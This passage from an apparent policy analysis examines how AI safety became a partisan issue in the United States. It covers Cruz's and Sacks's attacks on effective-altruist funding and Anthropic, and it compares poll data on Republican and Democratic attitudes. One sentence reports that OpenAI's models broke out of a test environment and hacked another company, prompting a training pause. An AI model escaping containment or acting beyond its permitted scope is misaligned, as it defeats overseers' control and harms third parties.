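In July 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the National Science Foundation which of its staff drew their salaries from outside groups. In his letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he cited Bordelon's article and wrote that large AI companies were influencing Biden's policy from the inside to advance "their own anti-competitive agenda."

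On September 13, less than eight weeks before the presidential election, Cruz sent a longer letter to Jason Matheny, RAND's president. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published this letter too. RAND had helped the White House draft Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, especially section 4, which covered the testing of powerful models. Cruz noted that Matheny sat on a trust that oversees Anthropic, that Open Philanthropy had given RAND about $16 million, and that RAND had researched misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security. He concluded that the people behind the AI rules were "the very same ones who helped the administration censor Americans' social media posts." Cruz gave RAND two weeks to answer. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists his requests, which included an account of every meeting with federal employees over five months.

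Cruz was right about the drafting, the grants and Matheny's seat on the trust, but wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies," because its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. It had close ties to the companies, though. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz told Politico that any profit from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy.

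Cruz's evidence of censorship was weaker. He cited RAND's research contracts and two papers on misinformation. In one of the papers, RAND researchers suggested that the government consider setting requirements for content moderation. But researching false information is different from getting posts deleted, and Cruz named nobody who had worked on both the misinformation research and the executive order.

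Raji and Venkatasubramanian had feared that effective altruists would make Congress neglect bias and misinformation. Cruz used the same reporting to suggest the opposite, that the network was part of a campaign to police both. Both complaints might be fair to an organization as large as RAND, but its donors can hardly be indifferent to bias while also being the main force behind rules against it.

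In November 2024, after Trump won the election, Cruz asked the attorney general, Merrick Garland, to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent. His letter became public in December. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, the Centre's leaders were based in Britain, its American branch had only a "virtual office," and its staff had lobbied in Washington. The Centre was also holding a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

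It is reasonable to ask a foreign group that lobbies Congress to disclose what it does. But Cruz added that the Centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy." His evidence was that it counted unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI, though many populist conservatives worry about jobs too. Cruz also listed a talk at one of Schumer's bipartisan forums among the reasons for an investigation.

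### From bias rules to safety testing

Republicans had long accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to delete posts. On December 18, 2024, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published a report arguing that the administration was now trying to control AI in the same way. Their argument has three steps:

1. Officials pressed AI companies to remove bias and misinformation from what their models produce.
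2. Officials also wanted companies to test powerful models and report the results, and in some cases to let the government examine a model before release.
3. Companies that need the government's goodwill will change what their models say to please officials.

The third step connects bias rules to pre-release testing. Officials would not have to ban an opinion if companies already feared a bad test result. The staff therefore wanted Congress to keep officials out of companies' decisions about algorithms and data, and to avoid rules that give the government leverage over developers.

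The first step is largely accurate, because the Biden administration used the word "safety" for risks ranging from discriminatory answers to weapons of mass destruction. In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find its flaws, and Biden's order gave "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of such flaws. Cruz had also quoted Vice President Kamala Harris, who talked about misinformation when discussing existential threats at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain.

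The second step is true but easy to exaggerate. Biden's order made companies report on models that might help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that might evade human control, but it did not let any official block a release. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to let NIST's AI Safety Institute examine new models before release.

The third step is a prediction, and people outside the Republican Party have made similar ones. *Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on ‘chilling threat’ to free speech*, published by the free speech group FIRE, describes how the group's president warned a House subcommittee about AI regulation. The House staff relied on his testimony. R Street Institute's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government* reports that members of both parties at the same February 2024 hearing worried about White House pressure on technology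 companies but disagreed angrily over who was to blame.

But presidents can put pressure on AI companies without safety testing. In February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company tried to limit what the military could do with it. Congress can also restrict what testers look for. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does not list misinformation among the dangers the government would test for, although an ambitious official might interpret the item on civil liberties to include bias. A senator worried about censorship could ask for an explicit ban on testing a model's output for political opinions and still vote to test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

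Vice President JD Vance made both the censorship and competition charges at an international summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he said, according to the transcript in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), and he spoke instead about "AI opportunity." Vance argued that restricting AI would unfairly help dominant companies, and he promised that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship." The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative news site, also reported his caveat that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window." A Republican who heard only the opening would probably have concluded that AI safety was something the other side cared about.

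On March 13, 2025, House Judiciary Committee chairman Jim Jordan wrote to 16 companies asking for their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content. Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the recipients, which ranged from OpenAI and Anthropic to Adobe and Salesforce but did not include xAI, the company of Trump's ally Elon Musk. A year later, House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) announced that Jordan had written to ten technology companies about their contacts with European officials. Those recipients included xAI but not Anthropic.

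Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, made the same connection between bias and testing in 2025. In the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he accused the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, of promoting left-wing AI laws with federal money. His main example was a bill in his home state of Texas, sponsored by Republican Giovanni Capriglione, that originally required testing before anyone could use an AI system. Cruz's office said the bill's safety standards matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender."

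Trump signed his own order on bias in July 2025. It directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. The order applies to government purchases, and any customer may set requirements for what it buys. But companies often sell the government much the same model they sell to everyone else, so officials who judge neutrality gain some of the leverage that the House staff had warned about.

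### David Sacks and regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency when he began a public feud with Anthropic in October 2025. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature." Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

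Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules to serve themselves, for example by shutting out rivals. To prove this charge against Anthropic, Sacks would need to show that the company lobbies for safety rules, that the rules would hurt its competitors more than itself, and that it wants them for that reason.

Anthropic openly lobbies for safety rules and supported the safety law that California passed in September 2025. It is less clear whether the law hurts competitors. Amodei (2025) responded to this concern in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, writing that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

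The exemption protects small startups, but it does less for a company that hopes to catch up with Anthropic. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $7 billion when Amodei wrote, 14 times the $500 million threshold. By August 2026 it was about $65 billion, or 130 times the threshold. A competitor would have to comply long before it approached Anthropic's size, and a fixed cost burdens a smaller company more. But publishing a safety plan is cheap compared with training an advanced model.

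Licensing would give Sacks a stronger case, because a company without a license could not compete at all. But Clark opposed licensing in 2023 because it "looks like picking winners." Anthropic also pressed California to soften a stricter safety bill in 2024, then stopped short of endorsing the amended bill. People who fear extinction from AI complained that the company was putting its business first. That episode is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush startups under heavy regulation, though it could fit a plan to get light regulation on Anthropic's own terms.

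Outsiders cannot settle the question of motive. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised that question about both sides, noting that Sacks and other White House advisers came from wealthy technology investment circles and that Anthropic was raising billions to build the technology it said it feared. But a company can support a good rule for selfish reasons. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, similarly argued that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety and labor laws, and that few diners would want to abolish those laws even though big chains probably find them easier to follow.

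Anthropic's staff made it easier to present the company as partisan. In 2025 it hired Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the AI Safety Institute under Biden, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on Biden's National Security Council. Biden's AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, also advised the company. By December Chhabra was testifying to a Senate subcommittee as Anthropic's head of national security (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Amodei had publicly supported Harris for president. He replied to Sacks that the company hired both Republicans and Democrats and that its advisory council included former senior officials from Trump's first administration. The same month, Reid Hoffman, a well-known Democratic donor, spoke up for Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*), which probably did little to reassure Republicans.

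In March 2026, Sacks again raised Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials, this time in response to a 2024 interview with the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen had said that Biden officials told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies" under government protection. MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of a conservative media watchdog, presented the hires as confirmation of his account, which relies on his memory of private meetings. The officials may have favored Anthropic while in government, but their later jobs don't prove it, because former officials of both parties often go to work for companies in the field they know.

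404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported that Sacks also accused Anthropic of making "woke AI." Amodei defended the company by citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found one of Anthropic's models less politically biased than most competitors' models. He admitted that no company's model is balanced in every reply. The exchange had begun within the previous week, with a talk about the dangers of advanced AI.

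### A billion dollars and the public's fear

In November 2025 Sacks moved on to the donors. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex," according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. His argument also has three parts:

1. A few effective altruist donors have given more than $1 billion to work on catastrophic risk from AI.
2. The money paid for a campaign to frighten the public.
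3. Americans would be much less afraid without the campaign.

The sum comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who tracks groups concerned about existential risk. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she had earlier counted about half a billion dollars since 2014, mostly from Open Philanthropy. That count left out money for work on bias, privacy, jobs and disinformation. In a post on X, Weiss-Blatt said that neither that figure nor a later one included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, which later hosted Sanders and Bannon.

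| | Before adding the Future of Life Institute | After adding its $665 million |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier count | $500 million | About $1.1 billion |
| Later count | $883 million | About $1.5 billion |

The institute's money makes up more than half of the smaller total. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, gave nearly all of it in a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021. The table is a fair guide to how much donors have given but a poor guide to the size of any campaign, because groups have not necessarily spent what they received.

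The donors are also as few as Sacks implied. Besides Moskovitz and Buterin, Weiss-Blatt named Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and is now a convicted criminal. She found that Open Philanthropy was by far the largest source of money. A field so dependent on one couple should expect questions about whose priorities it serves, and it would suffer badly if the couple changed their minds.

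Much of this spending went to technical research, including research at OpenAI and Anthropic, though Sacks treats all of it as persuasion in the second part of his argument. Weiss-Blatt calls the hundreds of groups on her map a "top down" movement, but organizations can share a donor and a vocabulary without being centrally directed. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups were "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks suggested.

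To support his claim that American donors had made the public afraid of AI, Sacks cited an international poll in which 83% of people in China saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39% in the United States. But the figure was 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. If donors explained the American result, they would also have to be frightening Canadians and the Dutch just as effectively. That is possible, but a cause shared by rich democracies is more likely.

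Americans' worries also differ from what the donors fund. Adelstein pointed out that most people fear immediate harms such as cheating, bias and job losses. But after Barack Obama shared a warning about AI and jobs in 2025, Sacks described it as part of an influence operation by effective altruist billionaires. Workers would worry about losing their jobs without any such operation. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that "leaders across the political spectrum" shared the organization's view of the risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work to manage them.

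The money may have had more effect on Congress than on the public. Legislators had few staff members who understood AI in 2023, and Open Philanthropy helped supply people who did. Romney was frightened after testimony from a researcher at RAND, which had just received Open Philanthropy grants. The grants do not make the testimony wrong, and RAND said its funders did not influence its conclusions. Still, Bordelon's reporting is much better evidence of influence in Washington than the Chinese poll is of influence over voters.

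### When rival companies joined the warnings

The accusation about money took a new form in the summer of 2026. Pirate Wires (2026), a technology publication, estimated that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would have well over $100 billion for philanthropy once both companies went public. More than 1,200 of them had just signed a statement asking the White House to help slow AI development. If those employees give heavily to AI safety groups, Cruz's phrase about a charitable arm of the AI companies will be more accurate than it was in 2024.

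In August the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict Anthropic might someday be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called the claim "complete and utter nonsense." Baker also said Amodei had turned the public against AI and so helped the campaign against data centers. Amodei replied on X that the public's hostility was "fundamentally a crisis of trust," and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

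Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI," referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans wait in line for a driver's license. Kahn reports that Sacks predicted models would queue for testing while China, without such rules, caught up. The two men could have argued about this policy without mentioning effective altruism. Sacks's objection deserves an answer, since an understaffed agency could delay a harmless model for months.

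A month later the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI also called for slower development. Their statements were hard to attribute to effective altruism. Musk had helped Trump win in 2024 and was competing with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The charge of regulatory capture remained more plausible, because leading companies share an interest in keeping newcomers out. Basu reported that Trump's venture capitalist allies saw the warnings as a ploy by dominant companies to lock in favorable rules.

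Sacks, who had by then left his government post, replied that companies that believed they were moving too fast could slow themselves down and did not need Washington to force competitors to do the same. Johnson repeated the argument within days. There is some evidence that a company can do this. After its models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company in July, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August.

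A two-week pause after an accident is much less damaging to a company than a long slowdown, though. A company that held back for a year would lose customers and researchers to competitors that did not, and one of them might build the dangerous model anyway. This is why the companies wanted rules that applied to everyone. Sacks's reply is still awkward for them, since they could have shown they were serious by slowing down first. But Sacks accepted for the sake of argument that the danger may be real, and the hosts of *All-In* had said in 2025 that AI posed an existential risk. In 2026 the disagreement was increasingly about who should act.

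### Whether the labels reached voters

Sacks's March post about the Biden hires drew nearly 60 million views. That count can include repeat views and views by people who are not American voters, and it does not show how many people read or believed the post. The charges also appeared in conservative publications such as The Federalist and the *New York Post*. Conservatives who follow politics closely have therefore had many chances to hear that AI safety is a cause of Democratic donors. Zaller's model predicts that they would be the first to accept this claim, since it comes from their own side.

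No published poll appears to show whether words such as "doomer" or "effective altruist" change what Republicans think about AI safety, though researchers have tested a related accusation, political bias, in an experiment. The simplest test of the labels would give Republicans the same warning about AI and tell a random half that effective altruist donors had paid for it. If support for safety rules fell only in that half, the label would be the cause. A second version could name a conservative donor, to find out whether people object to the party connection or to billionaires funding the warning.

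Speaking in Ireland in September, Trump attributed the warnings about AI to "a lot of negative forces" without naming them. Republican voters can absorb that message without having heard of Dustin Moskovitz. They might object more readily to Anthropic's spending on the midterms, because campaign money is a familiar complaint. Mike Rogers, a Republican who had every reason to know what the White House thought of Amodei, still credited Amodei with changing his mind.

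## What polls show about Republican and Democratic voters

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI in so many ways that a politician can find figures to support almost any account of where the parties stand. Some of the confusion comes from combining four attitudes that do not always go together: worry about AI, support for safety rules, distrust of the companies that build it, and a preference for one party's handling of it.

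### Worry about AI

In June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans said they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to say this, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. The share of all adults who said this rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

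Democrats and Republicans were also almost equally concerned about AI in a University of Wisconsin survey from October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. The paper's tables are more reliable than its summary, which contains an error. In the summary, 84.2% of Republicans and 74.1% of Democrats expected at least some benefit to society, but the table gives 75.6% and 75.5%.

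Before asking about risk, Eom and colleagues explained AI to respondents with examples that included self-driving cars, photo apps that recognize faces and apps that recommend music. After reading that list, respondents were probably not thinking about losing control of AI.

Political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked about catastrophe more directly in April 2025. They found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*).

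The parties looked further apart in September 2026. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called AI's risks "very serious," compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. YouGov interviewed people on September 18–21, about a week after Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax.

The phrase "very serious" may account for some of that 24-point gap, since the parties could differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll by a group that wants tighter regulation, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned about AI than excited, a gap of 9 points. The gap was slightly wider for the strongest answer, "mostly concerned," which 40% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans chose. That 12-point gap is only half of YouGov's, so strong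 worry probably did become more Democratic during 2026. It is hard to say by how much without the same question from a year earlier.

Milder worry was still common in both parties that month. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) described concern about the pace of AI as bipartisan. They reported on a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, published on October 8, in which 64% of adults answered "too fast" and only 8% "too slow." About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers, as Labow (2026) also reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

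People who say they are worried about AI may be worried about very different things. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks on Interstate 35. Others worry about electricity and pollution. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, reported a 13-point party gap on AI's environmental effects, the smallest for any industry in the poll.

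### Support for safety rules

Majorities of both parties usually favor more regulation of AI. In the Massachusetts poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate it strictly. Eichen and colleagues found that party had no significant effect once they accounted for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology, and concluded that the parties were "of one mind."

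That conclusion is too strong. Most Republicans are conservative and most Democrats are liberal, so comparing a Republican with a Democrat of the same ideology removes much of the difference between the parties. The analysis better supports the claim that party loyalty added little beyond ideology in early 2025.

The size of the partisan gap depends heavily on what pollsters ask people to judge. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, a consumer group that favors regulation, cites a September 2025 Gallup poll in which 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. A few months later, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reported that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Unlike Gallup's question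 about a principle, Annenberg's asked people to judge the record of a government that Republicans controlled.

Voters did not yet see regulating AI as they saw regulating business in general. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a November 2025 poll in which the progressive group asked likely voters what worried them more about regulating AI, and then about regulating business in general. Most Democrats and most Republicans gave opposite answers about business, but 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans gave the same answer about AI. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman's theory implies that voters will divide by party on AI if they start to connect the two subjects, and repeating this pair of questions would be a simple way to track whether that happens.

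Republicans also disagree among themselves. In a poll Politico published in May 2026, only 13% of 2024 Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to work out. Trump voters split 42% to 42% on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

Politico also separated Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement from those who do not. Asked to choose between making AI safe and beating China, 54% of the non-MAGA group chose safety, even if China developed AI faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% choosing each option.

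The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, has published some of the most detailed evidence that Republican voters want rules for AI. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed nearly 6,200 voters, with extra interviews in five Republican states and Michigan. Nationally, 71% considered AI "a big threat" or "concerning," and about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. 69% would hold a company responsible if its AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% would if the system gave instructions to a terrorist. Toscano and Stone describe support for regulation as strong among both Trump and Harris voters.

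Pollsters also showed people statements about AI without naming the speakers, so nobody could take a cue from the speaker's party. Of those surveyed, 44% agreed with Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man," while 35% agreed with Trump's adviser David Sacks that the country should cut red tape to help its companies win.

Polls on preemption are easy to misuse, because people can favor national rules without wanting to block state rules in the meantime. Politico found that 59% of Trump voters and 51% of Harris voters would rather have the federal government set the rules. But when the AI Policy Institute offered letting states regulate until Congress passed a law as an option, 54% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose it. Another 19% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans said states should be free to set their own rules.

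### Trust in AI companies

Trust in AI companies has become more partisan. In the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, Axios reported. The gap also grew for Nvidia, Meta and other companies that depend on AI. In the 2026 poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

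Anthropic was an exception, with a gap of only one point even though its feud with the Trump administration had made national news. Perhaps few Republicans had heard about the feud or cared. But Republicans were warming to most AI companies, and without the feud they might also have rated Anthropic much higher than Democrats did. In that case, the small gap would be an effect of partisanship.

Pew's figures on AI companies are an example of a partisan gap that widens while majorities of both parties stay on the same side. The table, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), shows the share of people with little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly.

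| | Republicans who doubt the companies | Democrats who doubt the companies | All adults | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 60 of 100 | 59 of 100 | 59% | 1 point |
| 2026 | 53 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 59% | 12 points |

The share of Republicans who doubted AI companies fell by 7 percentage points, while the share of Democrats who did rose by 6. The national figure did not change. The gap between the parties grew twelvefold, but most Republicans and most Democrats still doubted the companies.

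A Republican senator who wants to restrain the companies still has a narrow majority of her party's voters on her side. If the national figure stayed at 59% and the parties were the same size, a 16-point gap would mean that 51% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats were doubters. With a 20-point gap, the Republican share would fall to 49%.

The Demand Progress poll found a wider partisan gap, perhaps because it asked specifically about safety. In that poll, 78% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans did not trust AI companies to give safety enough priority. YouGov (2026) found that Republicans are also more likely than Democrats to trust the technology itself, though only 35% of all Americans trusted it in February.

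### Which party voters trust on AI

Polls differed on which party had the advantage on AI before the midterms. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll published on September 15, 2026, voters trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%, a lead within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, noted that AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* then gave Democrats a "significant advantage." Two weeks after the *Times*/Siena poll, Democrats led by 42% to 29% in Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders reported that few Americans thought either party had an advantage.

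Timing explains the difference between the Quinnipiac and Times polls better than sampling does. The Times published its poll only days after Amodei called for a slowdown and Trump dismissed the idea, so its respondents had less time to absorb the dispute. A more Democratic sample at Quinnipiac is a weaker explanation because Democrats had smaller leads in its poll than in the Times poll on both the economy (6 points versus 7) and immigration (3 versus 7).

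In the Quinnipiac poll, 16% of voters gave no opinion on which party would do better on AI, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the other six issues. Another 13% volunteered that there was no difference. The lead on AI also differed by 15 points between two polls in the same month, so it does not yet amount to issue ownership.

Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's record on AI, but many Republicans are undecided. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September poll of likely voters, 77% of Republicans approved of the job he was doing overall, but only 40% approved of his AI policy. Another 42% were unsure, and 18% disapproved.

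### The party gaps side by side

The gap is the difference between the parties in percentage points, except for OpenAI's reputation, which is a difference in scores.

| Subject | Pollster and date | Sample | What people said | Dem. | Rep. | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | National sample | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| Worry | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
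| Worry | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 2,519 adults | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| Worry | YouGov, September 2026 | National sample | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Rules | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | National sample | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Rules | Gallup, September 2025, in Public Citizen | US adults | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 |
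| Rules | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Rules | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Require, not just allow, safety review before release | 70% | 62% | 8 |
| Rules | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Put safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
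| Companies | Demand Progress, November 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | Distrust AI companies to prioritize safety | 78% | 58% | 20 |
| Companies | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| Companies | Axios Harris, 2026, in Axios | National sample | OpenAI's reputation score | Lower | Higher | 12 |
| Politicians | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | 73% | 8% | 65 |
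| Politicians | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 18% | 68 |

The gaps are by far the largest when the question names a politician. But the 65-point gap Annenberg found on Harris and Trump was the smallest of the eight issues it tested. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

### The party in the White House

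Voters tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, whatever the subject. Pew's polling on AI regulation shows how large this effect can be. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, under Trump, Democrats were the more doubtful party, at 74% compared with 61% of Republicans.

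Much of the reversal happened quickly. In March 2025, about two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats told Pew they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Few voters could have had time to judge Trump's AI policy by then. National averages can hide this kind of swap. Fox News found in early 2026 that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in 2023.

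The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll shows a similar effect among the same people on the same day. When respondents heard about testing that the federal government was already doing with AI companies, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported it. When they later chose between light oversight and a formal safety review like the one for new drugs, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans chose the review. The sample included only about 350 people from each party, so either gap could be off by 7 points or more. Still, Republicans seem to like safety testing better when they hear that a Republican administration is already doing it.

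The party in power explains less about opinions on regulation in principle. The surveys of state legislators and local officials found Republicans less favorable than Democrats to regulating AI even under Biden. Republicans' general worry about AI exceeded Democrats' by about 15 points in 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president, but the difference was gone by mid-2025. The change of president could explain this, but OpenAI, Meta and other companies were also growing closer to Trump at the time, which could have made Democrats more worried regardless of who was president.

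As a rough guide, the party in power could explain nearly all of the change in confidence in federal regulators, some of the change in views of companies and in worry about AI, and little of the disagreement over how much to regulate AI. Under a Democratic president, Democrats would probably trust AI regulators again but might still distrust OpenAI.

### Economic beliefs, ideology and perceived risk

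Two academic studies seem to disagree about whether politics shapes opinion on AI. The first surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on whom AI would help and whom it would hurt. Sophie Borwein and four colleagues published the results in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, and Dolan (2026) describes them in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*.

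Borwein and her colleagues found four groups of people who gave similar answers to many questions, including whether AI would lower prices and whether it would assist workers or replace them. Some people expected AI to help workers and give consumers cheaper, better products, and they tended to favor retraining and education. Others expected companies to use AI to replace workers and save money, and they preferred policies to slow or stop job losses, including bans on some systems. These beliefs lined up with existing political preferences, so the researchers warned that politicians could easily exploit the division.

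In a second, much larger study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, but only 2,012 of them were American. Support for regulation was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk, and did not differ significantly between left and right.

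Lundgren and Tallberg also showed people pairs of made-up regulatory plans. The plans differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People picked plans that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than plans that put innovation first. The other two differences mattered only about a quarter as much. Americans preferred safety and government authority but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Left-right ideology did not change what people wanted from a plan.

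Both studies can be right. Borwein and her colleagues asked about jobs and prices, which the parties have long argued about. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about regulation in the workplace, policing and war, and measured ideology rather than party. "Left" and "right" also mean different things in China, India and the United States, so a combined result for seven countries could hide a difference among Americans.

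Comparing the effects of perceived risk and ideology is also difficult because politics may affect how risky people think AI is. Suppose Republicans hear from Trump that the danger is a hoax, become less worried and then want less regulation. An analysis that compares only people with the same level of worry would miss most of his influence. Lundgren and Tallberg's analysis of general support for regulation included perceived risk, so it cannot rule out this kind of influence. Their test of the made-up plans found no difference between left and right, and this result is more convincing because the test simply compared the two groups.

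### How firm the answers are

People who answer polls about AI don't always know much about AI policy. In the Annenberg survey, 78% said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but that doesn't mean they knew what Trump or Congress had done about it. The 42% of Republicans who could not rate Trump's AI policy were probably being honest, and others may have rated it based on their general opinion of him.

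AI also competes with more familiar worries. When Toscano and Stone asked parents what concerned them about their children's future, 38% cited AI's effect on their children's job prospects. More cited childhood health (51%), safety from crime (50%) or the quality of education (47%), and far fewer cited climate change (21%). These worries are only a loose guide to what decides a parent's vote, and exit polls are a better one.

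The wording of a question can change the result. The AI Policy Institute asked its June sample to agree or disagree with three statements, including one that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch." Between 82% and 86% agreed with each. When it described specific plans for safety testing and gave arguments for and against them, support ranged from 59% to 71%. People may have liked the plans less than the statements, but they also agree more easily with a claim when they aren't given the other side.

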